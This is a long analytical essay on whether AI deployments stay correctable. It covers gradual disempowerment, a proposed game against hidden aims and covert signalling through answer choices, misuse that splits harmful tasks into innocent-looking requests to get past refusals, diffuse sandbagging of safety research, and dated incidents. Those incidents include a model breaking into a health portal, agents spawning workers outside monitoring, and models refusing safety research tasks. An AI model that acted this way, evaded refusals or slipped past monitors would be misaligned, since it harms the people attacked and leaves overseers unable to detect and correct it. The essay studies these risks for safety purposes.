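A slow loss of human influence doesn't by itself break the low-stakes condition. If bad actions are spread over several years, developers should be able to retrain a model many times before the harm adds up. Christiano made this point when he introduced the condition. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision matters much in that world, but things can still get steadily worse if people cannot understand the pieces.

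Accumulated influence breaks the condition only if it changes the deployment, either by raising the stake bound ρ, so that one action can do more, or by weakening correction, so that the latency k grows. A deployment can meet the condition on its first day and fail it two years later, without anyone being able to tell exactly when it stopped meeting it.

### A thousand small steps

Suppose AI takes over decisions in 1,000 irreversible steps, each covering 0.1 percent of the decisions that people still make. Although no step moves more than one decision in a thousand, people end up with 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the decisions, and AI has the other 63 percent.

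Christiano's guarantee would rule this out if the transfers counted as errors. If every transferred decision is treated as lost value, ρ is 0.001V, and if the developer retrains after each step, k is 1. Ignoring the unspecified multiple, ρk√T is then 0.001V × 1 × √1000, or about 0.03V, so a system that learned from its mistakes would lose around 3 percent of the total.

It can lose 63 percent only if nobody marks the transfers as mistakes. This could happen because people want each transfer or because an AI is pursuing a hidden aim through acceptable work. Buhl and colleagues cover this case with an extra term for a flawed training signal, ρε′T. If the signal is wrong about every transfer, ε′ is 1 and the term equals V, so the guarantee gives no protection.

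The result also depends heavily on the word "irrevocably". If people took back 1 percent of the AI's decisions at every step, its share would level off at about 9 percent.

Drift in ρ and k can be just as hard to notice. In the earlier example, ρ is a millionth of V, k is 100 and the shortfall over a million decisions is at most about 0.1V. If ρ and k each grow by 1 percent a week, this limit rises by about 2 percent a week and reaches V after 116 weeks. ρ might grow because more systems come to rely on the AI's output, or because a company rewards good behaviour with wider permissions. k counts decisions, so it grows whenever the AI speeds up and the people correcting it don't.

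### Two ways to lose control slowly

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had already described how such a decline might happen. He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and he proposed an alternative with two parts.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him decide whether he should. As AI gets better at whatever people can measure, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and automated systems pursuing simple goals work against attempts at reform. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, because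 many of them really will be getting richer.

In that story, k grows because developers and voters rely on reports and statistics to notice when something needs correcting, and the AI is optimising those same reports.

The second part adds AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. At first these systems make themselves useful. Some fail visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people deal well with these small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that warns them of a larger one. Meanwhile, society grows so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack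 then sets off a few failures, these cause more, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well.

In this scenario, ρ grows over time. A fault that would have wasted a day's work in the first year could start an unrecoverable collapse in the tenth. The build-up takes an enormous number of actions, but the critical number Z falls as it proceeds, so a few failures at a bad moment may eventually be enough to cause the collapse. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders find that an order has been ignored and that their attempts to respond meet the same problem.

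### Losing influence without a hostile AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over society even if no AI wanted influence. People steer society deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer it without trying, because economies, cultures and states have always needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

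About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms produce what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and people lose the influence that wages gave them over what the economy produces. People might still be rich in absolute terms while their share of economic power shrinks. In the worse case, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

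**Culture.** Ideas and customs used to need people to survive and spread, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, which removes that limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered later training data, and unrelated models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

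Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its population with AI would depend on its citizens even less. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

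Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems may not keep each other in check, because a remedy in one often increases the strain on another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it protects their income but gains power over them just when it no longer needs their taxes.

This account fits the low-stakes condition awkwardly, because every AI in it may be doing what its developer wants, so the error rate ε could be zero. But people outside the AI companies become less able to demand a correction by striking, boycotting or voting for a regulator. Christiano's k does not include this loss, because he assumes that somebody with the power to order retraining will want to.

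The shift could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such a team is more efficient but its work reflects the assistant's values more than those of its human members, important work could drift away from what people want even while a person still signs off on it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. That criticism is fair for predictions of total displacement, but dependence on AI can keep growing after progress stops. Companies are still finding uses for the models they have, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) predicts major changes in the world even if models never improve again.

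Nobody can yet say how much dependence is too much. The open research questions listed by Kulveit and colleagues include how to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect that they were losing control until they had already ceded authority. It suggests that methods like those used to forecast time series might give earlier warning, once someone has defined what to measure.

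### Ownership, votes and warnings

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most people may stop earning wages, but he argues that somebody still owns the AI systems, so if AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments can tax them. He sees a danger that a few people end up with nearly all the power, which would be very bad but would not disempower everyone.

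Kulveit replied beneath the essay that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has little say over how the government uses it. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter answered that a person who loses her savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, because people without wages have nothing to fall back on if the same legal protection fails.

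Some historical evidence supports each side. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. But one reader of Davidson's essay noted that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. If that is the right comparison, the decisive moment would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual shift.

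Davidson's second argument is that well-behaved AI would warn people. The few dozen leaders who run the most important states and companies would have truthful, superhuman AI advisers and strong reason to stop competing before they lost everything. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

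Kulveit doubts that dozens of people really control a state or a large corporation, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. An AI aligned with a government might therefore protect the government's interests against its own president. If it obeyed the president instead, the country would be moving toward a personal dictatorship. Another co-author thought that leaders might understand the warning and still accept the loss in return for a century of wealth and power.

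Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. Companies might stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and might then deceive themselves about having done so. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't think the risk was large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it and that truthfulness may carry over to other areas.

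Davidson's third argument bears most directly on the low-stakes condition. He thinks most of the work can wait because people can study a slow problem and respond as it develops, with AI to help them. This in effect assumes that the condition holds for society as a whole. That is reasonable while people can still reverse what they have handed over, and Davidson may well be right about the early years. But the argument can't show that people will keep that ability, because it already assumes they will.

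### What would it cost to go back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic means of restoring it. Permanent disempowerment requires both, and dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either.

Most dependence on AI can be undone, though it takes money and effort. A company can rehire programmers, and a ministry can go back to human analysts. Christiano thought people might make a large-scale effort to reduce their reliance on fragile machines, but he expected it to be very expensive, and he thought states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect limits on AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the reward for evading it.

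Companies can still stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. How much a company would lose by going back therefore depends on what its rivals do as well as on how much work it has delegated.

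Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum announcement of the paper, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, as the decline of the aristocracy was. On that view, the buildup of influence could be irreversible without being a catastrophe. But aristocrats who lost their privileges still lived in a society run by people, with much the same needs as their own.

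### Figures on delegated work

The best public figures on dependence come from Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have given an estimate of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

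A second measure covers research as well as code. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" refers to AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5, where the AI would also find the problem and deploy the solution without a human (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

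These numbers are less precise than they look. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risks.

Other organisations delegated less when they last gave figures. Fortune (2026) reports that AI was generating about 30 percent of Microsoft's code in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions on GitHub in the United States. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

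Delegation can also fall. In September 2025, Anthropic classed about half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, as automation, and 77 percent of businesses' use of Claude through its API. By January 2026, Anthropic found that collaborative use had risen back to just over half of Claude.ai conversations, although automation still dominated business use through the API.

None of these figures measures a loss of control. The 80 percent figure covers only who wrote the lines, and people at Anthropic still choose the goals and can refuse a change or reverse it later. Compilers took over writing most machine code decades ago, and programmers did not lose control of their computers. A laboratory could also let an AI lead every project and need only a month to manage without it, while another could delegate a tenth of its work and never be able to take it back.

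They do give some reason to expect k to grow. A typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but k depends on volume. Human review has become a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before merging it. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai. The check is useful, but it makes correction depend on the same family of models that writes the code. Raj reports that Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August. At that rate, a fault that took a week to correct would have a k of over 200 million.

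A better test of dependence is to take the AI away and see how well people manage. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this with experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Programmers may be losing skill too, though the evidence is only anecdotal. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, and another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The Polish study did not test how quickly the doctors could regain their skill. If a few weeks of practice would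 restore it, the dependence is still reversible.

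## What if every step looks harmless?

People can see when they are handing over work to an AI, but harm is harder to notice when it comes from work that looks good at every step. Suppose a laboratory repeatedly asks an AI which experiment to run next. Each time, eight choices would be sensible, and the AI recommends the one least likely to expose a flaw in the laboratory's safety method. Anyone who reviews a single recommendation will find it reasonable. After 200 recommendations, the reviewers have recorded no errors and nobody has found the flaw.

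This deployment may technically meet the low-stakes condition, because no single recommendation matters much. But developers can train away only behavior that the judges mark as bad. Retraining more often, which shortens the correction latency k, doesn't help when every round rewards the same habit.

Christiano's regret calculation has no such gap, because it uses U, the true expected value of each decision. If the 200 recommendations together lose a tenth of V, each loses 0.0005V on average, and a judge who could compute U would give them lower scores. Real judges can only assess something like whether the advice is sound, and each of the 200 recommendations is sound.

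Other harm arrives all at once, when the last of several pieces is in place. Suppose a hidden weakness works only if five pieces of code are all present. Since U is defined assuming good behaviour after each decision, the first four pieces count as harmless and the fifth counts as harmful as the whole weakness. If the weakness is serious, the stake bound ρ is large and the deployment fails the condition, even though the fifth piece may look as ordinary as the first. The critical number Z doesn't help either, because it counts individually bad actions and a judge would find none.

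### Choosing among good answers

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team describes the gradual kind of harm in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Coding and research advice are under-specified tasks, meaning many different answers are correct. Over many queries, a misaligned AI can choose the correct answers that serve its own aim. It might leave weak points in a company's code for later use or, as Pfau suggests, keep quiet about a research direction it knows of.

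The formal set-up has four parts.

- x is a query and y an answer. Queries come from some distribution μ.
- R(x, y), the visible reward, is the score between 0 and 1 that the developer gives an answer.
- A\* is an agent with near-optimal average visible reward. Nobody can efficiently find the best answer to every query, so near-optimal is the most a developer can ask for.
- S is a hidden reward, which a misaligned agent would like to maximise.

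The developer accepts any agent A whose average score is within a small margin δ of A\*'s:

E[R(x, A(x))] ≥ E[R(x, A\*(x))] − δ, averaged over queries x from μ.

Some of the agents that pass this test may also score highly on S. The team wants a training method that rules out those agents while keeping the visible reward high, and that works even though nobody knows what S is.

The margin, δ, lets a misaligned agent pass even if some of its answers score lower because they are harmful. If δ is 0.01 and a harmful answer scores 0.1 less than a clean one, the agent can answer one query in ten harmfully. One commenter on the essay guessed that most of the difficulty comes from this margin.

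The team also considers a version without S, in which the agent sends hidden information through its choice of answers. A choice among eight equally good answers can carry three bits, so 1,000 such choices can carry 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters of plain text. The team reasons that if developers could keep this channel narrow, the agent would also struggle to optimise for anything besides R.

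### A game that punishes favourites

A natural remedy is to make the AI choose at random among good answers, so that its choices cannot all favor the same outcome. Developers could reward randomness directly, but the team sees two problems. Training probably cannot reach the ideal policy in most cases, and an AI that falls short of it can add plenty of randomness that doesn't matter, for instance by varying variable names in its code while inserting the same weakness every time.

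The team therefore proposes a game between two AI players. Alice does the work, and Bob tries to catch her favouring something.

1. Bob sees the query and chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some answers "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the rule does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that his rule does not label evil.

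"Evil" is only a label here, and Bob doesn't need to know what is actually harmful. Suppose a query has eight equally good answers and Bob's rule labels one of them evil. If Alice always gives the same answer, Bob learns to label that answer evil, offers one of the other seven instead, and wins every time. If she gives each of the eight equally often, he wins one time in eight, and she cannot do better than that. Step 4 protects Alice when a query has only one good answer, because Bob has no substitute to offer.

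The team sketches a proof that the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) if computing power is unlimited and every answer either succeeds or fails. In that equilibrium, Bob labels one successful answer at random, and Alice chooses among all the successful answers with equal probability.

To work out how often Alice's answer would be harmful, the team assumes that each bad answer has a good one near it that would earn about the same score. It calls this the symmetric solutions assumption. The assumption would hold if every bad output were a good one with a subtle flaw that somebody could remove without lowering the score much. The team concludes that at least half of Alice's answers would then be good, which meets its deliberately weak starting goal.

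That conclusion seems to need a stronger assumption. The team has not yet defined "near", and several bad outputs might share one good neighbour. If a clean program has ten flawed variants that score just as well, choosing among the eleven at random with equal probability gives a flawed one ten times out of eleven.

The team acknowledges that, with unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same policy as rewarding randomness directly. They hope the game gets close to that policy much faster, because developers can restrict Bob to rules that fit in a short prompt. A short prompt can describe a preference for one software library but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing by renaming them. This works only if short prompts can pick out every harmful kind of answer, and Bob and Alice might collude if they share a hidden aim.

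The team offered no experimental results. In the comments, it suggested training a model to write vulnerable code, then training that model on the game and checking whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

### Half bad, or almost never bad?

One commenter thought the game could make a good AI worse. If Bob's rules are about harm, Alice can beat them by always giving harmless answers. Bob then does better by flipping the rules to label harmless answers evil, so Alice must sometimes give harmful ones to evade him. She would end up harmful about half the time, even if she would otherwise have been harmless. The commenter saw no way to reduce that rate to near zero and thought the proposal would fail as a result.

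The team replied that its assumption had obscured what it expected. It thinks nearly all high-scoring answers are harmless, so an AI that chose among them in the ideal way would almost always be harmless too. The commenter pointed out that this argument relies on the ideal policy, which the team had tried to avoid by restricting Bob's rules.

The team then distinguished three levels of safety. At the weakest level, Alice's answers cover almost all the reasonable options. At the middle level, she may still give harmful answers, but she struggles to make them serve the same aim. At the strongest level, harmful answers of every kind are rare. The team thought the two weaker levels were not too hard to reach, but doubted that the game could achieve the strongest for backdoors in code, and conceded that this was basically the commenter's point.

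Whether the middle level is enough depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 choices, each of which moves a research programme one step towards or away from some hidden aim. If every choice moves it towards the aim, the programme moves 10,000 steps. If the choices are random, it typically ends up about 100 steps from where it began, even though about half of them were bad. Security flaws do not cancel out like this. If half of 10,000 changes to a program each contain a flaw, the program has 5,000 flaws, and an attacker may need only one. The game is therefore more promising for research advice than for code.

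### Staying close to what people would do

The commenter preferred to penalise an AI for doing what people would not do. A person takes over partway through a piece of the AI's work and continues it as effectively and safely as possible. Developers train a second AI to imitate such continuations, then penalise the first AI for departing from them. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the AI gives answer y with probability P(y) and the imitator gives it with probability Q(y), the penalty in bits is

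Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/Q(y)].

If people would use an insecure software package once in 10,000 times and the AI always uses it, the penalty is log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. If people would pick each of eight sensible experiments equally often, the penalty for the AI that always recommends the least revealing one is only 3 bits. The method is therefore strongest against harmful actions that people would rarely take, and weaker against an AI that consistently chooses something people often choose.

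The team objected that this method would hold back systems more capable than people and would need a continuing supply of human work. They did not want to assume such a supply for AI that does AI research at roughly human level or above. They said they could imagine preferring the commenter's method if they had cheap access to capable people.

### Misuse in pieces

There is better evidence that people can divide a harmful task so that no single request reveals it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites fraudsters who used language models to seek remote jobs under false identities. A request to draft a cover letter looks harmless even when the application is fraudulent.

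Brown and colleagues measured the effect with 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They chose questions that weak models usually got wrong and a safety-trained model refused to answer. The table shows the share of correct answers when they asked each question directly and when they split it across innocent-looking requests.

| Model | Direct request | Divided requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
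| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Dividing a task into steps helped most against the models that refused most. The best of the other attacks on GPT-5 reached only 18.7 percent. Division worsened results on harmless questions, which models rarely refuse, so the gain seems to come from avoiding refusals.

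These numbers don't measure real harm. Guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test, and Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it. Picking the right answer also does not show that a model could carry out an attack. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that came to light in September 2025, run by what the company calls a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split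 the work into tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

Correction did begin in this case, because the sustained activity exposed the operation. At its peak, Claude was handling several requests a second, a rate no human team could have matched. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so it did not have to wait for retraining. But it acted only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and a slower campaign would have been harder to spot. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

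Most of this relies on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. People chose the harmful aim, so the campaign is not evidence that an AI would split an attack into harmless-looking steps on its own initiative. But it does show that an overseer can approve thousands of individual tasks without noticing that together they form an attack.

### Slightly worse work on safety

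An AI with a hidden aim could also do slightly worse work across many safety research tasks, which researchers call diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic listed it as a risk pathway in its February 2026 report and included it again in its April update.

Suppose scores on research tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and an AI deliberately scores one point lower whenever the task concerns safety. No reviewer could see that in a single task. A comparison with other research would need about 1,600 tasks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. A large company could collect that many, but it would struggle to make the comparison fair, because safety tasks may be harder and could produce the same gap even if the AI were doing its best.

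The commenter on *Unexploitable search* thought training could deal with part of this. The team's main example was an AI that gives sound advice on experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. If judges compare two answers side by side, the one that points out the oversight should win, provided they can recognise its value, so the AI would lose reward by keeping quiet. The team answered that some harmful choices are easy for a model to find but very hard to explain to a person, and that harm can be spread over steps that no judge sees together. The commenter did not deny this but maintained that the example was ordinary sandbagging, which seems right.

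Side-by-side comparison also depends on the AI sometimes giving the better answer during training. If it never mentions the oversight, the judges never see a better answer to prefer. Buhl and colleagues' safety case also needs assurance that the AI isn't holding back in this way.

Diffuse sandbagging may nevertheless be a weak way to do harm. If an AI makes safety research 5 percent less productive, a programme that should take 100 weeks takes about 105. That could matter if work on more powerful models continues at full speed, but a failed experiment or a departing colleague can easily delay a programme as much. To do more damage, the AI would have to hold back more, which is easier to detect, or withhold the few ideas that matter most. If one idea in 200 accounts for half of a programme's value, withholding it hardly changes the AI's average score. But the sandbagging would then no longer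 be diffuse, because a single omission would do most of the damage.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four frontier models, although two of them frequently refused safety research tasks. A refusal delays the work more than a slight drop in quality would, but researchers notice it at once and can reassign the task. The result is stronger evidence against blatant sabotage than against diffuse sandbagging, which may never produce an act that anyone could confirm.

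### Reading the whole history

Overseers could judge a long series of actions together. Brown and colleagues tested this with automated detectors. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A small detector trained on divided requests scored 0.76 on single requests and 0.79 when it saw a user's most suspicious requests together. A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A user's history is useful evidence, then, especially for the larger model. But when harmful requests were only a small part of the history, false alarms rose significantly for every detector.

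False alarms take up reviewers' time. Suppose a company has a million users, 100 of whom are dividing up a harmful task, and its detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 50,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in 600 flags would be correct. If reviewing each flagged user's history takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take about 12,500 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work for one person.

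The company must also be able to trace every request to the user who sent it, as Brown and colleagues assume, and keep the records. A user's records reveal much more than a single request does. Questions about a medicine, a custody hearing and a cheaper flat may together reveal an illness and a divorce that the user never mentioned. Even with these records, the company cannot see what the same person asks another company's model.

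Privacy is less of an obstacle to finding diffuse sandbagging, because an AI company would mostly be reading records of its own research. But it would have to compare the AI's answers across many projects and employees, since the sandbagging comes from the model rather than from any one user. That is too much for people to read, so the company would need another AI to do most of the reading, and that AI might overlook the same things.

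Even after finding a harmful pattern, the developer does not know which action to change. If judges give a single bad mark to a set of 200 recommendations, training must spread that one signal over all of them, and k is at least 200. A laboratory that reviewed its AI's advice this way might eventually check which experiments the AI never recommends, but it would already have run 200 of the wrong ones.

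## Are failures found and corrected in time?

Reviewers may miss a pattern spread over 200 sensible recommendations, but anyone who sees an AI break into a government website will recognise it as a failure. The damage from such an obvious failure depends on how quickly somebody notices and acts. The low-stakes condition requires a small correction latency k, and developers and governments have published enough dates to show how long correction takes.

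The delay has three parts: from the bad act to its detection, from detection to containment, and from containment to changed behaviour. The total delay multiplied by the rate at which the AI makes decisions gives k. Developers' delay in telling those affected after detecting a failure has caused much of the public anger. It does not directly affect k, but victims cannot begin repairs until they know about the failure.

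### The dates

Most of the dates come from the developers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* provides a better check on the dates of an intrusion into an Australian health-statistics portal, because it draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November 2026. Two of Anthropic's failures appear in its risk report of August 2026, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. A dash in the table means that none of the accounts gives a date.

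| Failure | Start | Discovery by developer | Containment | Changed behaviour | Notice to those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 27–29 April | 29 April, by rollback | 29 April |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for contractors | May 2025 | — | April 2026 | not applicable | 14 August 2026 |
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | probably 25 May 2026 | — | — | 16 September 2026 |
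| Anthropic's three breaches | April 2026 (earliest) | July | — | — | 30 July |
| Contractors obtain an Anthropic access key | April 2026 | about two weeks later | within 90 minutes | not applicable | 14 August |
| Gemini intrusions | May 2026 | — | — | — | September |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | by 12 August | 15 September, by the agency | — | 10 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 13 July, by Hugging Face | — | July |

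The entry for Google's Gemini has the least detail. The Ukrainian-language site bzh.life reports that the model got into the systems of three real companies on its own during a cybersecurity test. The site repeats the claim that this was the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. We have no date of discovery for the Gemini case, so we know only that several months passed before the public heard of it.

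### Who notices

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Users helped it notice, because they could see the model's flattery in their own conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

Nobody was watching the Medicare portal in this way. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California), it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public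 health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics.

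OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. They found it while searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs, a search prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. As thezvi points out, Anthropic also found its breaches only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. These delays therefore depend partly on when the Hugging Face attack happened. If it had come in October instead of July, OpenAI might not have found the Medicare intrusion until November.

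People can also see a failure without recognising it. Before the GPT-4o update went out, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI admitted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that a team at the company saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but did not escalate the matter.

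Visible damage makes detection easier. An employee at Anthropic gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied something instead, Anthropic might have had no reason to investigate.

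The longest delay in the table involved a disabled safeguard rather than a misbehaving AI. Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers likely to help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges without them. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the company from logging what they would have flagged, so this traffic never reached reviewers.

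Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate safety testing. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argues that someone would need repeated conversations over weeks to get meaningful help with a weapon. This is a reasonable argument that the harm takes many actions, but a filter that is off for eleven months leaves time for many conversations. A developer that estimates k from the speed of its monitoring is assuming that the monitoring is running.

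### From knowing to stopping

Developers can act quickly once they know about a failure. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a software flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation) that same day. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

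Containment takes longer when it depends on someone outside the company. Only Services Australia could close the hole in its portal, and OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. After a weekend and several rounds of checks, they took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the intrusion. Another agent, or a criminal, could have used the same hole in the meantime.

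The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI had evidently discovered the intrusion before it fully understood it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

By then, OpenAI had set targets for how quickly it would publish such failures. It announced the targets on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six earlier cases. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been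 a complex case, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so those cases were published 38 to 114 days after discovery. Faster publication would warn other developers sooner, but it would not make the company correct its own models any faster.

### What a system does in the meantime

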